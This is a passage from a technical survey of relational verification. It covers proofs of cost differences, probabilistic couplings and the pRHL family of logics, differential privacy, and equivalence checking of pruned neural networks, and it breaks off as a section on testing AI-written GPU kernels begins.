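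The two methods have quite different requirements:

| | RelCost | Potentials and anti-potentials |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Functional programs | Numerical programs with loops |
| Similar structure | Needed for tight bounds | Not needed |
| Form of the cost | Formulas in the types | Polynomials |
| Inputs | Sizes and number of differences | Known ranges, to get a single number t |

The second method also assumes that both programs stop. For an endless loop with zero cost, an anti-potential with any starting value would satisfy the conditions, because the condition on the final state would never apply. The method could then give a lower bound of a million, even though the true cost is zero.

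Neither method has been shown to work on large codebases. The code analysis tool Infer does run on industrial ones, but it performs a much simpler check. As Žikelić and colleagues describe it, Infer computes an upper bound for each version and warns if the bound's polynomial degree goes up, say from n to n². It would not warn about a change from n to 2n + 5. Since it compares only upper bounds, the absence of a warning doesn't prove anything about the difference in running cost.

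### From counted steps to running time

All these proofs are about a count, which leaves out much of what determines running time. For example, reading a number from main memory can take dozens of times as long as reading it from the processor's cache, but both may count as one step. In *CrossCheck I*, Dall'Olio (2026) proves upper bounds on an abstract cost and notes that industrial tools for real-time systems add a separate analysis of the processor's timing.

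What a proof counts matters even more on parallel hardware. Adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, whether a program goes from left to right or adds them in pairs, so counting additions would show no difference between the two versions. But with enough processors, the pairwise version finishes in 10 rounds. Çiçek and colleagues suggest adapting RelCost to count the longest chain of steps that must wait for each other, which would be 999 for the left-to-right version and 10 for the pairwise one.

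Cryptographic code should take the same time whatever the secret data is, so attackers can't learn the secret by timing it. RelCost can prove a cost difference of 0 for a password comparison, but it measures cost in abstract steps. *Relational Hoare Logic for Realistically Modelled Machine Code* (2025) works with machine code and a model that records events inside the processor. It proves that the sequence of these events depends only on the public inputs. This is stronger than proving an equal step count, but it still relies on the model including every event that affects timing.

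So a cost proof can't establish that a program is, say, 20% faster. Timing the program has its own problems. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software*, Ye, Ghai and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write faster versions of programs and prove them equivalent to the originals. They measured the speed-ups separately because the proofs don't cover speed. They cite an experiment that timed 500 pairs of identical programs. The apparent speed-up averaged 1.12× and reached 1.91× in the top 5% of pairs. Timings also cover only the inputs that someone chose to run.

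A cost proof has no measurement noise and covers every permitted input, so it could show that an optimisation removes function calls or memory accesses on more than the benchmark's inputs. Ye and colleagues suggest that future rewrites come with both a cost proof and a measured speed-up. They warn that a program with a better proved bound may still run slower, because the bound can hide large constants.

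A single threshold describes a speed-up poorly. Suppose we swap the two programs from the first example, so that the candidate costs n and the reference costs 2n + 5. The best threshold is −5, because the candidate saves only 5 when n is 0, although it saves 105 when n is 100. The formula −(n + 5) describes the difference exactly, and the tool of Žikelić and colleagues can check such a formula if the user supplies it. The tool can't search for the best formula, since one may be tighter on some inputs and another on others. To prove that the candidate costs at most half as much as the reference, we can count each of the candidate's steps twice and prove a threshold of 0. The doubled cost is 2n, which is always below 2n + 5.

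### Recent work

Some newer systems put results and cost into one statement. In *Decalf* (2023), an inequality between two programs means that they behave identically and that the first costs no more than the second, which is what one would want to prove about an optimisation. *Potential Functions as Types* (Grodin, Chu and colleagues, 2026) builds on the same line of work and adds automatic inference for a limited class of programs. The inference uses linear programming, like the method of Žikelić and colleagues, and also produces a certificate that the bound is correct.

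With a certificate, users don't have to trust the search. In the small example, anyone can use the numbers c₀ = 0, c₁ = 0 and c₂ = 1 to confirm that n + 5 ≤ 105 with a line of arithmetic. Dall'Olio's checker takes a program annotated with invariants, potentials and similar multipliers, and verifies them using only integer arithmetic. He proved in Lean that any certificate it accepts gives a true upper bound. Bounding a cost difference also requires a lower bound for the reference program, which most cost analysis tools don't compute. *Two-Sided Amortized Resource Analysis* (2026) is an attempt to verify lower bounds with types.

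## Programs that make random choices

Every comparison so far assumes that a program's result depends only on its input. Simulations, encryption and machine learning draw random numbers, so comparing single outputs fails. If a program returns the result of a fair coin flip, two copies of it will return different results half the time. Giving both programs the same random seed fixes this for exact copies but not for rewrites. If the reference returns the flip x and the candidate returns 1 − x, their outputs differ on every seed, although each returns 0 and 1 with equal probability.

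The proofs in this section therefore compare output distributions for each input. The basic measure is again total variation distance, the largest difference between the two programs' probabilities for any event. If the reference returns 1 with probability 0.50 and the candidate does so with probability 0.52, the distance is 0.02. For most programs, nobody can list the probabilities of all the outputs, so a proof has to bound the distance in another way.

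### Couplings

Suppose one random number u, uniform between 0 and 1, drives both coins. The reference returns 1 if u < 0.50, and the candidate returns 1 if u < 0.52. Each coin still has the right bias, but now they disagree only when u is between 0.50 and 0.52. The joint probabilities are:

| | x′ = 1 | x′ = 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| x = 0 | 0.02 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.52 | 0.48 | 1 |

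A *coupling* of two distributions is any table of joint probabilities whose row totals give one distribution and whose column totals give the other. Flipping the coins independently gives another coupling, in which they disagree with probability 0.50.

In any coupling, the probability that the two outputs disagree is an upper bound on total variation distance. When the outputs agree, either both belong to a given event or neither does, so the event's two probabilities can differ by at most the probability of disagreement. Using the shared number gives a bound of 0.02, while independent flips give a weaker bound of 0.50. The best coupling always gives the exact distance. Similarly, Kantorovich distance is the smallest average distance between the two outputs over all couplings.

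A proof may assume whichever connection between two programs' random choices is convenient, even though the real programs never have to share random numbers. Each program's output distribution is the same whether they share them or not, as Hsu (2017) explains in *Probabilistic Couplings for Probabilistic Reasoning*.

### Building a coupling rule by rule

Gilles Barthe and colleagues introduced *probabilistic relational Hoare logic*, or pRHL, in 2009 to verify cryptographic proofs. In this logic, {R} P ~ P′ {S} means that if the starting states satisfy R, there is a coupling of the final states in which every possible pair satisfies S. If S is x = x′, then x has the same distribution in both programs. *Relational reasoning via probabilistic coupling* (2015) pointed out that proofs in pRHL had always constructed couplings.

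Most of the rules are those of ordinary relational Hoare logic. The new one covers random draws, where `sample(d)` draws a value from the distribution d:

```
sampling      if   f pairs off the possible values of d with those of d′,
                   and each v is as likely under d as f(v) is under d′
              then {for every possible v, S with v in place of x
                    and f(v) in place of x′}
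                   x := sample(d)  ~  x′ := sample(d′)  {S}
```

The user chooses f. In the following example, the reference encrypts a secret bit b with a random key k. `xor` gives 1 if its two bits differ and 0 otherwise.

```
Reference                     Candidate

k := sample(fair coin)        k := sample(fair coin)
c := b xor k                  c := k
```

We want to prove that c = c′ at the end. Working backwards, we need b xor k = k′ before the last lines. The sampling rule then requires b xor v = f(v) for both values of v, so we choose f(v) = b xor v. This pairing is valid because it either leaves 0 and 1 alone or swaps them, and each value has probability 0.5. The encrypted bit therefore has the same distribution as a coin flip independent of b, so an eavesdropper who sees only c learns nothing about the secret. Pairing each key with itself would have failed for b = 1.

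Once f is chosen, the rest of the proof contains no probabilities, so an SMT solver can check it like any other relational proof.

The sampling rule cannot directly relate the coins with biases 0.50 and 0.52, since no pairing preserves their probabilities. One can rewrite them so that each program draws u from the whole numbers 0 to 99, with one testing u < 50 and the other u < 52. Pairing each u with itself then proves that the outputs agree unless u is 50 or 51. The logic cannot calculate that this exception has probability 0.02, so that step must be done outside it. *Coupling Proofs are Probabilistic Product Programs* (2016) gives one way to do this, by turning the pRHL proof into a product program that existing tools for single random programs can analyse.

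### Differential privacy and apRHL

*Differential privacy* is a relation between two runs of one program, on databases that differ in one person's record. The program is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every event E and every such pair of databases D and D′,

Pr[P(D) in E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[P(D′) in E] + δ.

These are the standard letters, and ε here is not a tolerance on outputs. If δ is 0 and ε is 0.1, one person's record can make any event at most 10.5% more likely, because e^0.1 is about 1.105. If ε is 0, the condition means that the total variation distance is at most δ.

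In 2012, Barthe and colleagues introduced the logic apRHL, which adds these two numbers to each statement {R} P ~ P′ {S} as a privacy bound (ε, δ). A typical step adds *Laplace noise* to a count c, such as the number of patients with some disease. In the whole-number version, the noise is z with probability proportional to e^(−ε|z|), and the program releases y = c + z.

Adding or removing one patient changes the count by at most 1, so |c − c′| ≤ 1. The probability of releasing y is proportional to e^(−ε|y − c|) in one run and e^(−ε|y − c′|) in the other. Their ratio is

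e^(ε(|y − c′| − |y − c|)) ≤ e^(ε|c − c′|) ≤ e^ε,

where the first inequality is the triangle inequality. Adding up over all y in an event gives the same bound for the event. This justifies a rule with precondition |c − c′| ≤ 1, postcondition y = y′ and cost (ε, 0). The rest of the proof can treat the noisy counts as equal, having paid ε for the privilege. Costs add up in sequence, so ten such releases with ε = 0.1 cost at most 1 in total.

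apRHL proves numerical bounds on how much probabilities can differ, which pRHL cannot do by itself. Hsu extended it, with pen-and-paper proofs, to cover two algorithms whose privacy proofs were notoriously easy to get wrong. One of them, Report-noisy-max, adds noise to several counts and reports only which noisy count is largest.

apRHL cannot handle a much simpler program called *randomized response*, in which a person with a yes-or-no secret flips a coin, then tells the truth on heads and gives a random answer on tails. The probability of saying yes is 0.75 if the true answer is yes and 0.25 if it is no. The ratio is 3, so ε is ln 3, or about 1.10. Avanzini, Barthe and colleagues (2024) explain in *A quantitative probabilistic relational Hoare logic* that apRHL has rules for standard noise mechanisms and for combining their privacy losses, but none for this pattern of sampling.

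### Average distance and EpRHL

*Proving Expected Sensitivity of Probabilistic Programs* (2017) introduced EpRHL, a logic for bounding how far apart numerical outputs are on average, which privacy bounds don't measure. Each statement in EpRHL has the usual precondition and postcondition, plus a distance d before the programs run, a distance d′ afterwards, and a function f(z) = αz + β, where α and β are not negative. The statement holds if, for any inputs that satisfy the precondition, some coupling of the outputs satisfies the postcondition and has an average d′ of at most f(d). When one piece of code follows another, their functions compose.

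The following loop keeps a running estimate w of the average of a list, by repeatedly picking a random element and moving w a tenth of the way towards it:

```
w := 0
t := 0
while t < T:
    i := sample(0 to n - 1)
    w := w + 0.1 * (a[i] - w)
    t := t + 1
```

We run the program on two lists of n numbers between 0 and 1 that differ only at position j. We want to know how far apart the two estimates will be on average.

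The relational invariant is that t = t′ and the lists differ only at j. We measure distance by |w − w′|, which starts at 0. Suppose it is d at the start of a pass. The sampling rule lets us pair each position with itself, so i = i′, and there are two cases:

- With probability 1 − 1/n, i is not j. Both estimates move towards the same number, and their distance becomes 0.9·d.
- With probability 1/n, i is j. The difference is now 0.9·(w − w′) + 0.1·(a[j] − a′[j]), whose size is at most 0.9·d + 0.1.

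Weighting the cases by their probabilities gives f(d) = 0.9·d + 0.1/n. EpRHL has a rule for this kind of weighted case split. The loop rule applies f once for each pass. Starting from 0, the bound is 0.1/n after one pass, 0.19/n after two, and (1 − 0.9^T)/n after T.

For a list of 1,000 numbers, the average distance therefore stays below 0.001 however long the loop runs. A worst-case proof could not show this, because a very unlikely run could pick position j every time and leave the estimates almost 1 apart.

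The same argument works for two different programs. Suppose the candidate uses the same list as the reference, but each read has a 0.001 chance of returning a wrong number between 0 and 1. Each pass multiplies the average distance by 0.9 and adds at most 0.1 × 0.001, so the distance again stays below 0.001.

The loop is a small example of *stochastic gradient descent*, a standard way to train machine learning models. Each pass picks a random training example and adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the *loss*, a measure of the model's error on that example. Training is *stable* if changing one training example barely affects the trained model's loss on any example, and this stability limits overfitting.

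Moritz Hardt and colleagues proved a stability bound in 2016, and the EpRHL paper verified it with the same case split. Suppose the loss has sensitivity at most L to the parameters, and each step has size α. When both runs pick an unchanged example, the distance between their parameters does not grow, provided the loss function is suitable (roughly, smooth and bowl-shaped). When they pick the changed one, each run moves by at most αL, so the distance grows by at most 2αL. They pick the changed example with probability 1/n, so after T passes the average distance between the parameters is at most 2αLT/n, and the average difference in loss is at most 2αL²T/n. With L = 1, α = 0.01, 10,000 passes and 50,000 examples, the bound on the average difference in loss is 0.004. This version of the bound doesn't apply to most neural networks because their loss functions aren't bowl-shaped.

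### Calculating backwards

EpRHL's loop rule requires both loops to make the same number of passes, fixed before they start. Handling the case split also takes some effort, because f has to be a single formula for the whole loop body. The *pre-expectation calculus* of Aguirre and colleagues is simpler to use. It starts from a distance between final states and works backwards through the code to a bound that depends on the two starting states. The rule for assignments is substitution, and the rule for sampling averages over any coupling the user chooses. If the two runs take different branches, the bound is infinite.

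A loop needs an invariant, but here the invariant is a number. Its average after a pass must be no larger than its value before, and when the loops stop it must be at least the distance we want to bound. For the running estimate, we can use

0.9^(T − t)·|w − w′| + (1 − 0.9^(T − t))/n

when t = t′, and infinity otherwise. At the end, t = T and this is just |w − w′|. At the start, w and w′ are both 0, so it is (1 − 0.9^T)/n, the same bound as before. Because the invariant doesn't mention a fixed number of passes in general, the rule also covers loops that stop at a random time, as long as the two runs stop together.

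Aguirre and colleagues showed that the core rules of EpRHL carry over to their calculus, and their stability proof for gradient descent is shorter than the one in EpRHL. They also bounded how quickly several card shuffles make any two starting orders of the deck indistinguishable. An extension of the calculus handles some pairs of runs that take different branches.

The result is only an upper bound, because the best coupling for the whole program may not be a combination of couplings for its steps. In a simplified version of one of their examples, the reference flips a fair coin for x and then one for y, while the candidate flips for y first. The final distributions of (x, y) are identical, so the true distance is 0. But a proof that pairs the first flips with each other and then the second flips can't give a bound below 0.5, because the values the second flips must match are already fixed,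 and a fair coin matches a fixed value only half the time.

### Numbers as assertions in eRHL

Avanzini and colleagues removed most of these alignment problems with eRHL. Its preconditions and postconditions are functions that map each pair of states to a non-negative number or infinity. The statement {φ} P ~ P′ {ψ} means that, for some coupling, the average of ψ at the end is at most the value of φ at the start. An ordinary relation becomes a function that is 0 where the relation is true and infinity where it is false. For the two coins, φ is 0.02, and ψ is 1 if the outputs differ and 0 otherwise.

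The main advantage comes from postconditions that are a sum of two parts, one about each program. The average of such a sum is the same for every coupling, so we can work through each program separately. Take two ways to choose a random number from 1 to 5:

```
Reference                     Candidate

x := sample(1 to 5)           x := sample(1 to 6)
                              while x = 6:
                                  x := sample(1 to 6)
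```

The candidate may make any number of random draws, so pRHL cannot match them with the reference's single draw. pRHL's rules cannot even relate a program that draws two random bits at once to one that draws them one after the other.

In eRHL, we fix a number k from 1 to 5 and use a postcondition that adds 1 if x′ = k and another 1 if x ≠ k. For the candidate's loop, the invariant is 1 if x′ = k, 1/5 if x′ = 6 and 0 otherwise. Rolling again gives an average of 1/6 × 1 + 1/6 × 1/5 = 1/5, the same as the invariant's value before the roll. The candidate therefore contributes at most 1/5 and the reference contributes 4/5, for a total of 1.

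This means the candidate returns k with probability at most 1/5, and the same is true for each of the five numbers. Since the loop stops with probability 1, the five probabilities add up to 1, so each must be exactly 1/5. The user has to prove separately that the loop stops with probability 1.

Randomized response works similarly. We can rearrange the definition of differential privacy as

Pr[P(D) in E] + e^ε · Pr[P(D′) not in E] ≤ e^ε + δ,

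whose left side is again a sum of two separate parts. If the true answers are yes and no, E is the answer yes, δ is 0 and e^ε is 3, the left side is 0.75 + 3 × 0.75 = 3, exactly the limit. Avanzini and colleagues also proved that a private algorithm becomes more private if it runs on a random sample of the records. An algorithm with ε = 1 and δ = 0 that includes each record with probability 0.01 has an ε of about 0.017. This too was beyond apRHL.

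With eRHL, cryptographic proofs can now include their probability calculations. One standard argument compares a random function with a random permutation, which never gives the same output for two different inputs. Someone who queries one of them Q times can tell the two apart only if the function repeats an output. With n possible outputs, their advantage is at most Q(Q − 1)/(2n), or about 1 in 37 trillion for 1,000 queries and 2^64 outputs. Earlier proofs used pRHL to show that the two agree unless an output repeats and other means to bound the probability of a repeat, while the eRHL proof does both.

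### What eRHL's completeness covers

Avanzini and colleagues proved eRHL complete for postconditions that split into a sum, if both programs finish with probability 1. This covers equivalence, total variation distance, differential privacy, every true pRHL statement about such programs, and Kantorovich distance when the distance between outputs is bounded. In early 2025, Barthe, Gao and colleagues extended the result to all bounded postconditions in *Complete Quantum Relational Hoare Logics from Optimal Transport Duality*, which also develops a similar complete logic for quantum programs. A later paper, *Complete Relational Logic for Infinite-Dimensional Quantum Programs with Unbounded Assertions*, gives a closely related logic for ordinary random programs that is also complete for unbounded postconditions.

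The proofs guaranteed by completeness may be long. They handle the two programs separately, so, as with self-composition, they can require a full description of how each program's loops affect its probabilities. When the programs have similar structure, a proof using a well-chosen coupling is usually far easier, and eRHL still includes the rules for such proofs.

### Tools

The main tool is EasyCrypt, a proof assistant for cryptographic and other randomized programs. It implements pRHL. An implementation of EpRHL in EasyCrypt has checked the gradient descent proof. In 2024 Avanzini and colleagues still listed building eRHL into EasyCrypt as future work.

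Other tools use the proof assistant Rocq. *Decidable By Construction* (2026) describes Clutch, which provides coupling rules for programs that pass functions as values, and Approxis, which adds bounds on approximation error. *Contextual Refinement of Higher-Order Concurrent Probabilistic Programs (Extended Version)* (2025) introduces Foxtrot, which uses approximate couplings for programs that run several threads at once.

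All of these still rely on people to choose the couplings. *GradInf* (2026) instead automatically rewrites a program into one that runs two coupled copies, by replacing each basic value with a pair. It does this to estimate gradients, meaning how a program's average output changes with its parameters. Sharing randomness between the copies can greatly reduce the noise in these estimates. For the coins with biases 0.50 and 0.52, the difference between two independent flips has a variance of about 0.5. If one random number drives both coins, the variance is about 0.02, so an equally accurate estimate takes about 25 times fewer runs.

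## Comparing two neural networks

A trained neural network is a program for which nobody has a full specification. For example, the developers of a network that recognizes digits can't write down which digit every possible grid of pixels shows. But developers often have two networks that should do the same job. To make a network smaller or faster, they may remove some of its neurons or connections (*pruning*) or store its numbers with fewer bits (*quantization*), and then may train it further. The original can serve as the reference program and the new network as the candidate.

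The networks in this section are built from layers of neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its layer's inputs, adds a constant, and applies the function ReLU(x) = max(0, x), which replaces negative numbers with 0. The last layer usually has no ReLU. A network that classifies inputs has one output per class and predicts the class with the largest output.

### Two kinds of equivalence

Let f be the reference network, f′ the candidate, and X a region of inputs, such as all images within a small distance of a given image.

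- f and f′ are *ε-equivalent* on X if, for every input in X, each output of f′ is within ε of the same output of f.
- They are *top-1 equivalent* on X if they choose the same class for every input in X.

The first property is an absolute tolerance limited to a region. Neither property implies the other. The outputs (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) are 0.02 apart but give different classes, while (10, 0) and (1, 0) are 9 apart but give the same class.

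These networks have no loops, so both properties are decidable, unlike equivalence of arbitrary programs. Deciding them can still take very long, because each ReLU either passes its input on or returns 0, so n neurons have up to 2ⁿ combinations. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proved that ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, and *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) proved the same for top-1 equivalence. All known methods for such problems take exponential time in the worst case. Practical tools therefore compute bounds that may be too loose, and refine them where necessary.

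### Carrying the difference through the layers

Suppose the reference is ReLU(2x), the candidate is ReLU(1.9x), and x is between 0 and 1. The reference's output is between 0 and 2, and the candidate's is between 0 and 1.9. From these ranges alone, the difference could be anywhere from −1.9 to 2. But both networks receive the same x, so the difference is 0.1x, which is between 0 and 0.1.

*Differential verification* bounds the difference between two networks' values at every layer, as well as the range of values in each network. Paulsen and colleagues introduced it in *ReluDiff* (2020). It needs one rule for weighted sums and one for ReLU.

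For a weighted sum, let x be the reference's value before the layer and y the candidate's. If the layer multiplies by w and adds b in the reference, and uses w′ and b′ in the candidate, then

(w·x + b) − (w′·y + b′) = w·(x − y) + (w − w′)·y + (b − b′).

The first term is the earlier difference, magnified by the layer. The other two are the difference the layer adds. This is the same argument as for composed programs, where the bound was K·ε₁ + ε₂. In the example, if the next layer multiplies by 3 in the reference and 2.9 in the candidate, the total difference is 3 times a number from 0 to 0.1, plus 0.1 times a number from 0 to 1.9, so it is between 0 and 0.49. This range is exact, since 6x − 5.51x = 0.49x. Computing each network's output range separately and subtracting would give −5.51 to 6.

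For ReLU, the rule depends on the signs of the two inputs:

- If both are positive, the difference stays the same.
- If both are negative, the difference becomes 0.
- If only one is positive, the difference is that input, with a minus sign if it belongs to the candidate.
- If the signs are unknown, the new difference is still between 0 and the old one, because ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers or moves them further apart.

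The method has to match each neuron with its counterpart in the other network. If pruning removed a neuron, the tool can substitute one that always returns 0.

### Zonotopes and splitting

Teuber and colleagues' tool, VeryDiff, represents sets of values as *zonotopes*. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and it contains every point we can reach by starting at the centre and adding each direction multiplied by some number between −1 and 1. Taking weighted sums of the values in a zonotope gives another zonotope, with no approximation. The multipliers also record where a value came from, so if two values depend on the same input, the shared part cancels when we subtract them.

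Now let x range from −1 to 1 in the first example, and write x = e₁, where e₁ is such a multiple. Before the ReLU, the values are 2e₁ and 1.9e₁, and either may be positive or negative. A zonotope can't bend at 0 as ReLU does, so the tool replaces ReLU with a sloping band that contains its graph, and adds a new direction for the width of the band:

- ReLU(2x) becomes 0.5 + e₁ + 0.5e₂.
- ReLU(1.9x) becomes 0.475 + 0.95e₁ + 0.475e₃.

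Subtracting the second from the first gives 0.025 + 0.05e₁ + 0.5e₂ − 0.475e₃, which ranges from −1 to 1.05. The input term e₁ nearly cancels, but the approximation errors e₂ and e₃ do not, because they are unrelated.

VeryDiff therefore uses a third zonotope for the difference. Before the ReLU, the difference is 0.1e₁. After it, the difference must be between 0 and 0.1e₁, and the band 0.05e₁ + 0.05e₄ covers every case. This band ranges from −0.1 to 0.1, about a tenth of the previous width, while the true range is 0 to 0.1.

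To prove ε-equivalence, VeryDiff computes the largest possible difference from this third zonotope. If that difference exceeds ε, the tool cuts the input region in half and checks each half separately. It chooses which input to cut by estimating how much each affects the width of the output bounds, both directly and through neurons whose sign is unknown. In the example, cutting at x = 0 gives the exact answer, because both ReLUs return 0 on one side and leave their inputs unchanged on the other.

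### Why plain top-1 equivalence is hard to prove

To check top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff takes each pair of classes k and j and uses linear programming to find the most by which the candidate's score for j could exceed its score for k while the reference ranks k first. If this amount is not above 0 for any pair, the two networks have the same top class throughout the region. Otherwise, the tool runs the suspected counterexample on the real networks and splits the region if their top classes match.

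A bound on the difference rarely helps here. If every output of the candidate is within ε of the reference's, the lead of k over j can shrink by up to 2ε. The reference's lead is close to 0 near the boundary between two classes, so even a tiny ε can't rule out a change of class there. The property is usually false on a large region, because pruning almost always moves the boundaries a little.

Teuber and colleagues proposed a weaker property. Classifiers commonly turn their outputs into probabilities with the *softmax* function, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the power of the output. The networks are *δ-top-1 equivalent* if the candidate chooses the same class whenever the reference gives its choice a probability of at least δ. A probability of δ implies that the chosen output leads every other output by at least

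ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the required lead is ln 9, or about 2.2. If every output differs by at most 1, the lead can shrink by at most 2, so the class can't change. For δ = 0.5, the required lead is 0, so the same bound on the outputs no longer rules out a change of class.

The condition on the lead is exact for two classes. With five classes and δ = 0.9, it also admits some outputs with a probability of only 0.69, so the tool may report an invalid counterexample. This can't cause a false proof. A bigger weakness is that the property doesn't cover inputs on which the reference is unsure, so any candidate passes if the reference never reaches the threshold.

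### Results up to 2024

The early tools differed mainly in how they treated ReLU. ReluDiff (2020) often fell back on plain number ranges when a neuron's sign was unknown, while NeuroDiff (2020) kept linear bounds. VeryDiff followed in 2024.

Teuber and colleagues tested ε-equivalence on two kinds of pruned network. The ACAS Xu networks, which give advice for avoiding collisions between aircraft, have five inputs and 300 neurons. The MNIST network, which recognises handwritten digits from 784 pixels, has two layers of 100 neurons. They set ε to 0.05 for ACAS Xu and 1 for MNIST. Each MNIST region surrounded one image. Either every pixel could change, up to a limit of between 3 and 6 grey levels, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels could take any value while the rest stayed fixed. Each tool had two minutes per problem.

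| Tool | ACAS Xu: proved, of 306 | MNIST: proved, of 701 |
|---|---|---|
| VeryDiff | 150 | 352 |
| VeryDiff without the third zonotope | 149 | 23 |
| α,β-CROWN | 121 | 175 |
| Marabou | 110 | 10 |
| NNEquiv | 37 | 0 |

On ACAS Xu, VeryDiff also found counterexamples to 153 of the problems, leaving only three open. Tracking the difference between the networks barely changed the number of proofs there, probably because five inputs leave few directions to split. With hundreds of inputs, splitting is much less effective and tight bounds matter more. NeuroDiff checks a slightly different property. On an MNIST comparison that included networks with three layers of 1,024 neurons, it proved 410 cases and VeryDiff proved 457.

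α,β-CROWN and Marabou are general verifiers for single networks. To use them, Teuber and colleagues combined each pair into one network that computes the difference, much like self-composition for ordinary programs. On ACAS Xu problems that both tools solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times faster than α,β-CROWN. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because every tool ran on a single processor thread and α,β-CROWN is designed for graphics processors. α,β-CROWN was also better at finding counterexamples on MNIST, with 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

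For top-1 equivalence, the third zonotope slightly reduced the number of proofs, from 895 to 885 on one set of MNIST problems, because computing it took time and brought little benefit.

The confidence-based property allowed much larger input regions, but the networks were tiny. Teuber and colleagues used networks with 40 to 160 neurons that classify particle jets at CERN. They let all 16 inputs vary at once, with limits ranging from 0.1 to 3 standard deviations. Of 1,600 problems, 1,427 had real counterexamples. Of the rest, VeryDiff proved 77 and α,β-CROWN proved 18. On problems both tools solved, VeryDiff's median speed-up was about 325 times. In one case, VeryDiff proved agreement at δ = 0.9 in five minutes. Without the third zonotope, it had covered only 19% of the region after ten minutes.

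The advantage shrank as the two networks' weights moved further apart and as the number of hidden layers rose from two to four. Errors from approximating ReLU build up from layer to layer.

These proofs also treat the networks as exact functions of real numbers. Teuber and colleagues note that there is no principled argument that the results of any available equivalence tool hold for floating-point arithmetic. The problem affects verification of single networks too. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a rule for counterexamples so close to the limit that rounding may determine whether they are valid. If the computed output meets the conditions for a counterexample only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool gets full points, but the result doesn't refute another tool's proof. One can verify the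 network's floating-point code directly, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) puts the upper limit for current software verifiers at networks of 64 to 512 neurons.

### Work since 2025

*SimCert* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) presents the most direct successor, a tool that carries the difference through both networks in a similar way. It evaluates the share of inputs in a region for which the two outputs stay within ε of each other, instead of requiring this for every input. This is useful when a pruned network is accurate except on a few rare inputs.

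SimCert first finds two linear functions of the input that bound the difference between the networks' outputs from above and below. It then uses Bernstein's inequality to bound the probability that a random input puts either function outside the tolerance ε. This bound is tighter when the difference varies little. In a one-dimensional example by Li and colleagues, it guarantees that at least 23.6% of inputs are within the tolerance, compared with 13.9% for an older method that ignores the variance. Both figures are far below the 78% calculated directly from the same linear functions, but direct calculation is harder with thousands of input variables.

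Their largest networks classify small colour photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection and have five layers of 2,048 neurons. This appears to be the largest pair with different weights in the recent work. Li and colleagues let 30 randomly chosen pixels vary and measured how far they could move, on a scale from 0 to 1, before the guarantee failed:

| Share pruned | ε | All inputs within ε | 99.99% of inputs within ε |
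|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.015 | 0.460 | 0.500 |
| 5% | 0.075 | 0.310 | 0.372 |
| 10% | 0.1 | 0.299 | 0.350 |
| 15% | 0.12 | 0.368 | 0.439 |

Giving up certainty for one input in 10,000 enlarged the permitted change by 9% to 20%. That gain may not justify the lost certainty if an attacker can choose the inputs.

Other recent work uses results about one network to verify the other. *MUC-G4* (2025) reuses parts of proofs about the original network when checking the compressed one. This worked better for quantized networks than for pruned ones, whose neurons behave less like the original's. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) works layer by layer to bound the gap between a pruned network and its original by a number τ. If the pruned network's highest-scoring output leads every other by more than 2τ throughout a region of inputs,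 the original must have the same highest-scoring output there. The result of verifying the smaller network then carries over to the larger one.

Two further tools address a network's sensitivity by comparing its outputs on two nearby inputs. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) extends VeryDiff's method to this problem and checks the core of its soundness proof in the proof assistant Isabelle. Earlier tools for its version of the problem reached 15 neurons, while this one handles networks up to 500 neurons wide, or with six layers of 50. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) splits problems on the sign of the difference between the two runs at a neuron, instead of the sign of one run's value. The same idea might help with two different networks, but the experiments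 did not cover that case.

These questions have also become easier to pose to general tools. The older version of the competition's standard format could not express a property involving several networks, but Ladner and colleagues report that the version released in 2026 can.

### How far this is from language models

The table counts the weights in some of these networks, leaving out the added constants. The last row is a language model for comparison.

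| Network | Neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest particle-jet network | 40 | 820 |
| ACAS Xu | 300 | 13,000 |
| Largest MNIST network used with VeryDiff | 3,072 | 2.9 million |
| CIFAR-10 network used with SimCert | 10,240 | 23 million |
| Mistral 12B | – | 12 billion |

Mistral 12B, which is small for a deployed language model, has about 500 times as many weights as the CIFAR-10 network. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) proved two implementations of Mistral 12B equivalent in about six minutes, but it compared code that should perform the same operations, not an original model with a pruned or retrained one.

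Memory is one obstacle. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) computed bounds for a single network with about a billion weights by dividing the work between two graphics processors. But that network had only one hidden layer, so it avoided most of the build-up of approximation errors. With the same technique on a network with six layers of 256 neurons, some bounds differed by more than 700 from those computed on one processor. The bounds were still valid, but far too loose to be useful.

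Language models have dozens of layers and use operations other than weighted sums and ReLU. Li and colleagues leave transformers, the design behind most language models, to future work. The regions are also a problem, because a proof about 30 pixels of one photograph covers a very small part of what an image classifier may receive, and users can send a language model almost any text. A language model's earlier output also becomes part of its input, so if a compressed model produces one different word, everything after it may differ too.

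## Checking AI-written GPU kernels with numerical tolerances

Nobody can yet prove that a compressed language model behaves like the original, but the code that runs a model is far smaller and easier to check. Much of that code is GPU kernels, which AI systems now write too. The usual test compares a kernel's output with a reference program's output and accepts small differences.

### GPU kernels and KernelBench

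A GPU kernel runs on a graphics processor in many threads at once. The threads form blocks, and threads in the same block can exchange values through fast shared memory. In this simplified kernel, 256 threads add up 512 numbers. Each thread runs the same code with its own number t, from 0 to 255:

```
part[t] := a[t] + a[t + 256]
barrier
if t = 0:
    total := part[0] + part[1] + … + part[255]
```

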